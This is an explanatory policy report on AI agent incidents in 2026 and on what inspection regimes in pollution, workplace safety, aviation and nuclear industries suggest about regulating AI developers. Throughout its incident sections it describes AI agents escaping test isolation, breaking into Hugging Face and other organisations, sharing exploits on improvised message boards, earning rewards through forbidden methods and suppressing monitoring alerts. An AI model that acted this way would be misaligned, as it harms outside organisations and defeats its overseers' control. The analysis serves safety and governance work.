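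California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges a much longer list of incidents at that company. He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, KPBS reports. The complaint mentions Australian government websites and the foundation behind Wikipedia, according to IBTimes UK. It also describes unauthorized access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has tested these claims yet, and losing control of an agent doesn't always mean that the agent attacked anyone.

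One of the alleged incidents bears on how well the repairs OpenAI made after July worked. On September 20, an agent in a training run escaped its isolated environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint, as IBTimes UK describes it, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff who received a severe alert should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If the allegation is accurate, detection had improved a great deal since July, but the response was slower than OpenAI's rule required.

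The table compares the five events with the most published detail. The last row relies partly on allegations. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure of that event.

| Event | What people decided | What they knew | Who noticed first | Time until the developer told the public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
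| Spying campaign, 2025 | Hackers picked targets and approved attacks | They intended the harm | Anthropic | About two months after detection | Banned accounts, better detection |
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Someone made a change without approval | That person knew about the change, but the motive is unclear | Users of X | A day or two | Published instructions, stricter review |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI staff let one test continue and restarted others after a takeover | Some knew about the message board, others about the takeover | Hugging Face | Eight days after the attack ended | Stronger isolation, more monitoring, new rules for stopping tests |
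| Anthropic's tests, from April 2026 | Staff ran hacking tests with faulty settings | Unclear | Anthropic, by its own account | Three to four months after the earliest test | Some hacking tests halted |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Staff let the run continue for two hours (alleged) | Monitors had flagged the escape (alleged) | OpenAI | About five days | A pause in training |

### Negligence, recklessness or reasonable error

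Switching off the models' filters for a hacking test was reasonable in itself, but it left the test environment's isolation as the main protection. OpenAI's isolation depended heavily on a shared software store.

OpenAI emphasizes that its agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. No engineer could have repaired those flaws beforehand, so failing to repair them was a reasonable error. The design is harder to excuse, because one unknown flaw was enough to let the agents out. The test was meant to find out whether the models could exploit software, and a reasonable person running it would expect them to try to exploit the software around them.

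The decision on June 27 is the clearest candidate for negligence. OpenAI's own report shows that staff knew the agents were communicating and moving through the network without permission, and that they advised letting the test continue. Stopping a test does little harm compared with an attack on another company. The published accounts don't establish how staff interpreted the activity. They were probably negligent if they thought it was harmless, but they were reckless if they recognized that the agents might attack outsiders and carried on anyway.

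The restart on July 7 is harder to classify because different people knew different things. The staff who investigated in June knew about the message board. In July, the leaders knew that agents had seized control of the store, but by OpenAI's account they didn't understand how the agents were cooperating. Perhaps nobody knew enough to be reckless. The company could still have been negligent, because a reasonable company makes sure the people who approve a restart know what the previous investigation found. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

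In its complaint, California accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. The first is an accusation of recklessness, while the second would also fit negligence. In a statement on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office leaves both possibilities open by referring to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure safety.

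The reason for the quick restart would also matter, since it could have been competitive pressure, as in the third blackout story. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Such a culture would tend to produce a restart after only two days of repairs, but an engineer who sincerely believed the repairs had worked might have made the same decision. None of the published reports shows that a competitor's plans influenced it.

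Anthropic's accident resembles the story of the engineer who didn't check the connection. Whether Anthropic was negligent depends on what its staff checked before the tests, which the available facts don't show. A careful team can get one setting wrong, but the tests with faulty settings went back to April, so the company had several months to notice.

### Careless people or misaligned systems

Bonta and OpenAI explain the July attack differently. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the attack a predictable result of OpenAI's culture. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Both sides have an interest in their explanations, since Bonta has to show that OpenAI did something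 wrong, and OpenAI looks better if the accident came from a scientific problem that its competitors share.

The strongest evidence for misalignment is that nobody at OpenAI asked for anything like the attack. The instructions ruled out other methods, and the agents' reasoning shows that they understood this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Wijk and colleagues also note reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other developers' agents. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

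The evidence of carelessness includes the three warnings before the attack, in late May, late June and early July, and protections that OpenAI had but wasn't using. For example, the company monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but hadn't focused that monitoring on research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was judging its own system and already knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received one on June 27 let the test continue.

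The two explanations are compatible. The attack on another company would not have happened if the agents had followed their instructions, if the isolation had held, or if staff had stopped the tests. In the last two cases, the agents' willingness to break the rules would still have been a worrying research finding. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The Uber crash had a similar mix of causes.

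People's decisions also helped make the agents misaligned. OpenAI trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate, gave it some tasks it couldn't complete, and rewarded it for getting results in forbidden ways. The company didn't intend to teach it to break rules, and it points out that checking every task is difficult when training uses so many. Still, AI researchers have known about such cheating for a decade, so developers bear some responsibility for misalignment.

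Ordinary care here means the precautions that a competent company could have taken with what it knew at the time. It would probably have prevented the change to Grok, because a second approver would have been enough. It would probably also have prevented Anthropic's accident, if checking the settings before the first test would have revealed the fault. It might not have stopped the spies from starting, since they deceived the model and Anthropic couldn't have known every trick in advance, but good monitoring limited how long they could continue.

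In the Hugging Face case, ordinary care would probably have prevented the attack in July. Staff could have stopped the tests on June 27, or waited to restart them until they had cut every route to the internet. But the same models would still have tried to cheat in the next test. Care can also fail, and a single failure becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. The escape in September happened after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its defenses, though ordinary care seems to have shortened that incident.

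Making models better behaved also has limits. OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into systems it wasn't supposed to touch. Suppose 5% of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attempt a break-in without these measures. A hundredfold reduction would leave ten. In July, a few agents made the crucial discoveries and hundreds of others copied them from the message board, so ten could be enough. A developer therefore needs both better-behaved models and an environment that stays secure when some of them misbehave.

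If carelessness explains most accidents, a rule requiring basic isolation, monitoring and authority to stop a test would remove most of the danger. But if models keep getting better at finding unknown flaws, a company could follow the rule perfectly and still have accidents. The events of 2026 support the rule, because basic precautions were missing, though they give much less reason to think it would be enough for more capable models.

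### What case reports leave out

Even the longest report on the July attack doesn't include enough data to calculate how often agents misbehave. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the tests, but Wijk and colleagues could not publish the exact number because OpenAI redacted some figures to protect its intellectual property. The share of agents that used the main message board would be 6% if there were 20,000 agents, but 1.5% if there were 80,000. The number of hacking tests that developers run each year is also unknown, so nobody can say whether 80 losses of control are many or few.

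OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents when California sued, according to IBTimes UK. If the state's figure of more than 80 is correct, OpenAI had disclosed at most a third of them. Counting reports could also make a careful company appear more dangerous than a careless one, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find and report more incidents. The count could also rise without an increase in accidents, since several developers began to disclose such accidents only after the attack on Hugging Face.

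Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, and they praise its openness. But OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and could remove nonpublic information from their report. OpenAI's response to the warnings was outside their remit, so the most important facts about the human decisions come from OpenAI alone. The investigators also acknowledge that, when drafting, they made some judgments partly out of concern that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in.

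The investigators had six days on site to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making mistakes and judging the attackers too charitably. They did not catch any of them lying, but they say they might not have noticed if one had.

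METR said a fuller investigation would need to establish whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the developer's repairs would reliably address the causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects this could take weeks or months. One participant in the online discussion of the investigation wanted the law to require such access after any sufficiently severe incident, whether or not the company agreed.

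The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage partly because the agents were looking for information about a test. The limited damage is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable model would do, or what the same model would do if its task gave it a reason to damage something. Hundreds of small accidents might never lead to a large one if the agents always stopped short of serious harm, but a single accident could be catastrophic if they didn't. The seven questions listed in the investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not include whether these agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

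## Inspection and regulation in other hazardous industries

Nobody has yet measured whether outside inspection prevents accidents at AI developers. But governments have inspected factories, oil rigs and aircraft for decades, and in a few places some companies got an extra visit or a more independent auditor by chance. Researchers have used these cases to study whether checking on a company changes what its managers do. The results concern harm that companies cause through their own work, so they are relevant to the engineer who didn't check the connection and the managers who knew it was open, but hardly at all to the man with a grudge.

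### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). The other plants went on choosing and paying their own.

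Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees (about $1,050) per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

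Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles and that 73% were just below it, at 75–100% of the limit. When the engineers measured the same pollutant at these plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

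The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, a modest drop relative to the usual spread of readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also risked the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserves for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten.

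The new rules changed several things at once, and the average fee nearly doubled, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Some cheating also continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% in that range. The results still led Gujarat's regulator to require random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong.

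### Why auditors tend to please their clients

A plant that chooses its own auditor can drop one who reports a violation, so auditors win business by being known as lenient. If both sides expect a clean report, the auditor also has no reason to spend money on measurements. Plants in Gujarat that chose their own auditors paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably making up at least some of their measurements.

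Auditors can be biased without being dishonest. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most professionals never notice the gradual pressure to slant their conclusions. They believe their own judgments are fair and that outsiders exaggerate the problem. If this is right, punishing fraud won't be enough to prevent biased audits, because many biased auditors don't think they are committing fraud.

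Moore and colleagues also describe how hard changing this arrangement is. In June 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to stop accounting firms from selling many other services to the companies they audited. The firms lobbied Congress, and the commission settled for making companies disclose what they paid the firms. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a stricter law in 2002, but it requires only the lead partner on an audit to rotate every five years, so the same firm can keep the client.

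Evidence from credit ratings is more mixed. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P did until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid more or had more to gain, and the average rise was a fifth of a rating category. But *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers also became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. The higher ratings may therefore have reflected better information.

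These findings are compatible with those from Gujarat. A bond eventually defaults or gets repaid, so investors can see which agency misjudged it, and an agency that gives everyone good ratings loses its value. In Gujarat, nobody was rechecking the chimneys until the experiment. An AI developer's careless testing may also do no visible harm for years, so its auditor is in a position more like a pollution auditor's than a rating agency's.

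### More inspections

The Gujarat project also tested whether more frequent government inspections would achieve more. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report on the project, gives early results. Recently retired staff of the regulator raised the number of inspections from about two to about four per plant each year. They found more violations and threatened more closures, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, a drop that could easily have been due to chance. The researchers suggested at the time that several steps still separated an inspection from any actual penalty.

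Five years later, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) put more emphasis on which plants were inspected. The experiment sent inspectors to plants at random. When the regulator chose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit those it expected to pollute most ten times a year. The researchers' model of the regulator's choices implies that the inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

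Random inspections worked better in California. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the state's safety agency picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible ones that it didn't pick. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%).

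Inspectors often make companies keep better records, which can make a workplace look more dangerous just after a visit. The same problem affects counts of AI incidents. To avoid it, Levine's team used workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own injury logs, as he explained in testimony to Congress (Levine, 2012). He also reported evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years.

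The California study found no sign that inspection destroys jobs and businesses, as opponents often argue it does. About 4.4% of the inspected firms closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, and employment was slightly higher at the inspected firms, though neither difference was statistically significant. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall. The study covered small firms in dangerous trades, so its findings may not apply to frontier developers, for whom a delay of several months could cost far more than a new machine guard costs a workshop.

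One explanation for the difference between the two places is that an employer usually loses money when a worker gets hurt, while a plant saves money by polluting. An employer who learns about an unguarded saw therefore has a reason to fix it, whereas a plant owner already knows about the smoke and needs some other incentive to reduce it. If so, an inspection may be enough to correct negligence, like that of the engineer who forgot to check the connection, but the managers who knew would also have to expect a penalty before they changed their behavior.

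Later studies of the US federal workplace safety agency suggest ways it could achieve more with the same number of inspectors. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each random inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9%. It estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to help choose which workplaces to inspect. The agency began issuing press releases about violators in 2009, and *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that one release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 more inspections would have. Employers seem to have feared how their workers would react. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so publishing inspection results might improve their compliance too.

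All these studies count common, limited harms such as cuts and broken bones, and reducing those doesn't necessarily prevent disasters. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on an evening in April 2010. Executives had visited the rig that day, partly to praise its crew for seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

### Challenger and the damage that became normal

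On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They wanted to wait until the rings were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier launch, 53°F (12°C), but the forecast was for freezing weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled the engineers. Hot gas escaped through a joint, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

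In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch back to 1981, when gas first damaged an O-ring in flight. The design allowed for no such damage, but the shuttle had returned safely, so engineers studied the damage and decided it was tolerable, and flights continued. When they later found more damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the managers were not knowingly gambling with lives and mostly followed NASA's rules. On her account, the launch was closer to negligence than to recklessness, and replacing the managers would not have fixed the problem.

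The Rogers Commission, the official inquiry, found that the top officials who approved the launch didn't know about the engineers' objection. NASA had cut its safety staff, and nobody invited a safety representative to the conference call that night. Some safety offices also answered to the managers whose work they were supposed to check, which put them in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors.

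OpenAI's staff may have felt a similar temptation in June 2026, because agents had already broken out of their test environment without doing obvious damage. In both cases, a limit written in advance would have helped if it listed the conditions for stopping work and nobody could change it on the day.

### Deepwater Horizon and a regulator with two jobs

The crew of the Deepwater Horizon was preparing to seal a BP well until the company was ready to produce oil from it. To test the cement at the bottom, the workers lowered the pressure inside the well and checked whether it stayed low. But the pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, a sign that oil and gas were leaking in. They explained this incorrectly, repeated the test through a different pipe, saw no flow and carried on. The explosion that followed killed 11 people, and the well leaked for 87 days, in a disaster that cost BP more than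 $60 billion.

The federal agency that regulated the rig, the Minerals Management Service, also leased out the seabed and collected billions of dollars a year from oil companies. The presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded that the agency had long put revenue ahead of safety. The agency's rules didn't require the pressure test or explain how to interpret one, so an inspector could have found the rig in full compliance. After the spill, the government separated safety regulation from leasing and revenue collection.

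The threat of liability did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon spill. Liability may fail to deter companies that can't afford to pay for the harm they cause, but BP could afford to pay. The workers who misread the well's pressure test didn't recognize the danger, so they weren't weighing $60 billion against a few hours' delay. A rule defining a failed test might have made a difference.

### The 737 MAX and a manufacturer that checked itself

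Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had developed the MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model, and it wanted to promise airlines that pilots of older 737s would need no simulator training. The plane had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. In both crashes, the sensor gave false readings and the pilots couldn't regain control.

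According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot encountered this problem in a simulator in 2012. He took more than 10 seconds to respond and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Boeing didn't share this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and key FAA officials didn't understand the change.

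After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that a US law passed in 2020 limited self-certification of critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

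The FAA let Boeing do so much of the checking that the agency could no longer tell when the company had left something out. Delegation made some sense because Boeing's engineers knew their product better than officials did, as AI developers know theirs. A regulator that relies on a developer's own safety tests needs enough skilled staff to repeat some of them.

### How flying became safer

Flying has nonetheless become far less dangerous. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024) estimate that air travelers worldwide faced a risk of death of about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Regulation can't account for all of this roughly 39-fold improvement, because better engines, navigation and weather forecasts also contributed. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that airlines also had a strong commercial reason to be safe, because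 frightened passengers don't fly. An AI company's customers may not notice a danger that falls mainly on other people.

One inexpensive part of the system grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when an airliner's crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

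In 1976, the US government set up a confidential system for reporting close calls in aviation. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal to apply the same principles to reports of AI incidents, by separating reporting from liability and creating independent investigators. Without that independence, companies and regulators can suppress reports or use them for political ends. The paper also argues that the investigators should be separate from the regulator, as they are in US aviation. A regulator that investigates a disaster may have to criticize its own decisions, as the FAA would have had to after the MAX crashes.

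Confidential reporting conflicts to some degree with using lawsuits to make developers careful. If California can use a confidential report as evidence against a company, the company's lawyers will tell staff to write fewer of them. But if a company could avoid liability by reporting everything, victims would lose their claims. One option, based on aviation's compromise, is to protect early reports of close calls and mistakes while leaving companies liable for actual harm. Such reports could have been useful in 2026. According to the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, improvised message boards had also appeared among other developers' agents.

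### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that better management can't prevent every disaster. He wrote the book after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident worse. Each fault was small, and nobody had foreseen the combination.

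Perrow thought two properties make such accidents inevitable. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways its operators can't predict or observe. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because they are more parts that can interact. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies that have both properties and could cause a catastrophe, including nuclear power.

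Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organizations that seemed to contradict him. Crews on US aircraft carriers land jets on a crowded, moving deck with very few serious accidents. They train constantly, have several people watch for the same mistake, and let even the most junior sailor on deck stop flight operations. In one much-repeated story, a seaman reported losing a tool that a jet engine might have sucked in. The carrier sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere while the crew searched the deck, and the next day his commanders praised him at a ceremony.

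In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of US nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's fit better. No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favor the Berkeley group, but Sagan found many close calls that the military had played down or failed to learn from. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear on a fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm that sounded at a base in Wisconsin was the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

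Three Mile Island is weaker evidence for Perrow than it appears. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, pointed out in 2001 that the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but without serious damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned that this could happen again, but the company never passed the warning on to the plants. A good reporting system could have prevented the accident, which Perrow considered normal.

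Perrow is probably right that no organization can foresee every combination of faults, but this doesn't make any particular accident unavoidable. His two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, are useful for design. OpenAI's hacking tests had both, because the agents shared a software store and quickly copied each other's discoveries. Giving each group of agents its own store would reduce the interactions, and requiring a person to approve new network access would loosen the coupling. Both changes would slow the work.

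### What carries over to AI

Airlines became safer partly because they could study many accidents and near misses, and no single crash could end aviation. AI developers can also learn from small failures when models escape from tests. But they have no small failures to study for an engineered pandemic, and the first one might kill millions of people. Reporting systems and inspections can therefore improve containment by trial and error, but precautions against the worst kinds of misuse have to come before the first incident.

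The small number of AI developers makes it harder to find out what works. Suppose ten companies had 80 serious incidents a year between them, and inspectors visited half the companies. An effect as large as California's would reduce the inspected group's total from 40 to about 36. Chance commonly moves a count of 40 up or down by about six, so a year of data would be too little to detect the effect. AI regulators will have to rely on evidence from other industries for a long time.

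AI also changes much faster than aircraft. Airlines fly the same type of plane for decades, so a careful approval stays useful. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that rapid change makes it hard for audits before release to keep up. This favors Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate the developer instead of each model, since a requirement to isolate tests and let staff stop them would also apply to the next model.

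Inspectors would also have to check how the parts of a system interact. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of AI audits, notes that aerospace has dedicated audits for this. An inspector who checked OpenAI's models and its package store separately might have missed the danger of combining them.

The most serious difference from AI is that pollution can be measured reliably. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter, and two teams could measure the same chimney and compare their results. Reliable measurement also lets the government put a price on harm. Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* reports that a later randomized trial in the Gujarati city of Surat cut particle emissions by 20–30% by letting plants trade permits to pollute. A similar market for catastrophic AI risk isn't possible because nobody can measure the chance that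 a model will help someone build a weapon.

The same problem affects proposals to make AI developers prove that their risks are acceptably low, as nuclear operators already must. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) is quite optimistic about adapting nuclear methods to AI. Nuclear engineers can draw on failure rates for pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable figures for how often a new model will deceive its testers. Their risk calculations might therefore be guesses stated with false precision.

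Other facts about a developer are easy to check. A second team can find out whether a test machine reaches the internet, whether a filter refuses a fixed set of harmful requests, or how long staff took to stop a test after an alert. The Gujarat reforms could work almost unchanged for these checks. A public body could choose the auditor, pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, and send someone else to repeat part of the audit unannounced. The main obstacle is the supply of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and probably far fewer organizations can examine a frontier developer.

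One proposal in the review of nuclear analogies would have private firms audit governance and security under public supervision, while public bodies run the most safety-critical model tests. This would keep the most important judgments away from people the developer pays. It would not remove every conflict of interest, because governments also want powerful AI for their economies and armed forces. An agency told both to speed up national AI development and to stop dangerous tests would have the same conflict as the Minerals Management Service.

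## Whether developers keep their voluntary promises

The inspectors and auditors in those studies were backed by a law or a court order. AI developers have made many of their safety decisions under only voluntary promises to governments or the public. Their record of keeping those promises is the most direct evidence of what they do when no law compels them.

### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

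In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Nine more companies signed over the next year. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

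Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

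The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero on all three questions about it, though the promise didn't suit some of their businesses because they hardly develop models.

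A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. The companies never promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting, and a detailed description of a security system could help a thief. A company with excellent security would score zero if it never described that security. Scores can also be too high. Companies that make no audio or video models automatically passed the watermarking questions for those models. Meta got credit for protecting children because of a partnership with an outside group, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

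The answers to individual questions suggest that companies did best on promises that matched their interests. All 16 published what their models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share nonpublic information with the government, and only Google and Inflection gave enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* points out that the companies might have done the same work anyway. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments, and only some said yes.

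### Looking at unpublished evidence

An assessment that goes beyond public documents needs the companies' cooperation. In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents working inside an AI company could deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could withhold confidential evidence from the public version but couldn't edit its conclusions.

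This is better evidence than a count of web pages, but it covers one kind of risk at four companies that agreed to take part, and it doesn't score how well they kept their promises. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR therefore can't lose a fee by being strict, as Gujarat's auditors could, but it could lose its access to the models.

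### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made one of the industry's clearest promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed it to pause the development of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

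Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The two-team race gives this argument some support, because a moderate safety floor for the leader alone made a disaster more likely. But a strict floor made a disaster less likely, although the leader then lost the race. A promise to stop until the safeguards are adequate is closer to the strict floor. The argument therefore explains why Anthropic didn't want to lose better than it shows that a pause would have made the world less safe.

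Critics can also object that the old promise mattered most when a pause would hurt the developer. A developer is more tempted to break such a promise when a rival is close behind than when it has a long lead, and the new policy no longer requires a pause when a rival is close. The best defense of the change is that a promise the company wouldn't have kept was worse than none, since governments might have relied on it.

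Under the new policy, Anthropic does now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders can check. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI that automates AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of problems such as the sample size and the wording. METR also thought the report had overlooked one way AI could substantially speed up research. This criticism is useful, but it doesn't stop a training run, which the old promise could have done.

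OpenAI's safety rules contain a similar escape clause. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that the company changed them in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Under such rules, one careless company can lead others to lower their standards even if no one believes the danger has fallen.

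### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic together announced or reportedly made at least five decisions to hold something back within nine months of the publication Transformer's report on Anthropic's new policy. The report was headlined "The end of voluntary pauses".

| Decision | Trigger | How long | What outsiders could verify | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI held back training, August | The attack on Hugging Face and the hacking skill of its new model, Astra | Two weeks for some training; the largest run waited until August 28 | Little beyond OpenAI's statements | Anthropic also paused some training |
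| Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training environments, summer | Its models had broken into real organizations | Several weeks | The outside testers knew their work had stopped, but the training pause was invisible | OpenAI also paused some training |
| OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models, September | An agent had escaped from a training run | No end date announced | Little beyond OpenAI's statements | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 |
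| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | It gave up a release planned for October | Anyone can see that a release is missing, but not why | Google began releasing Gemini 4 models in mid-October |
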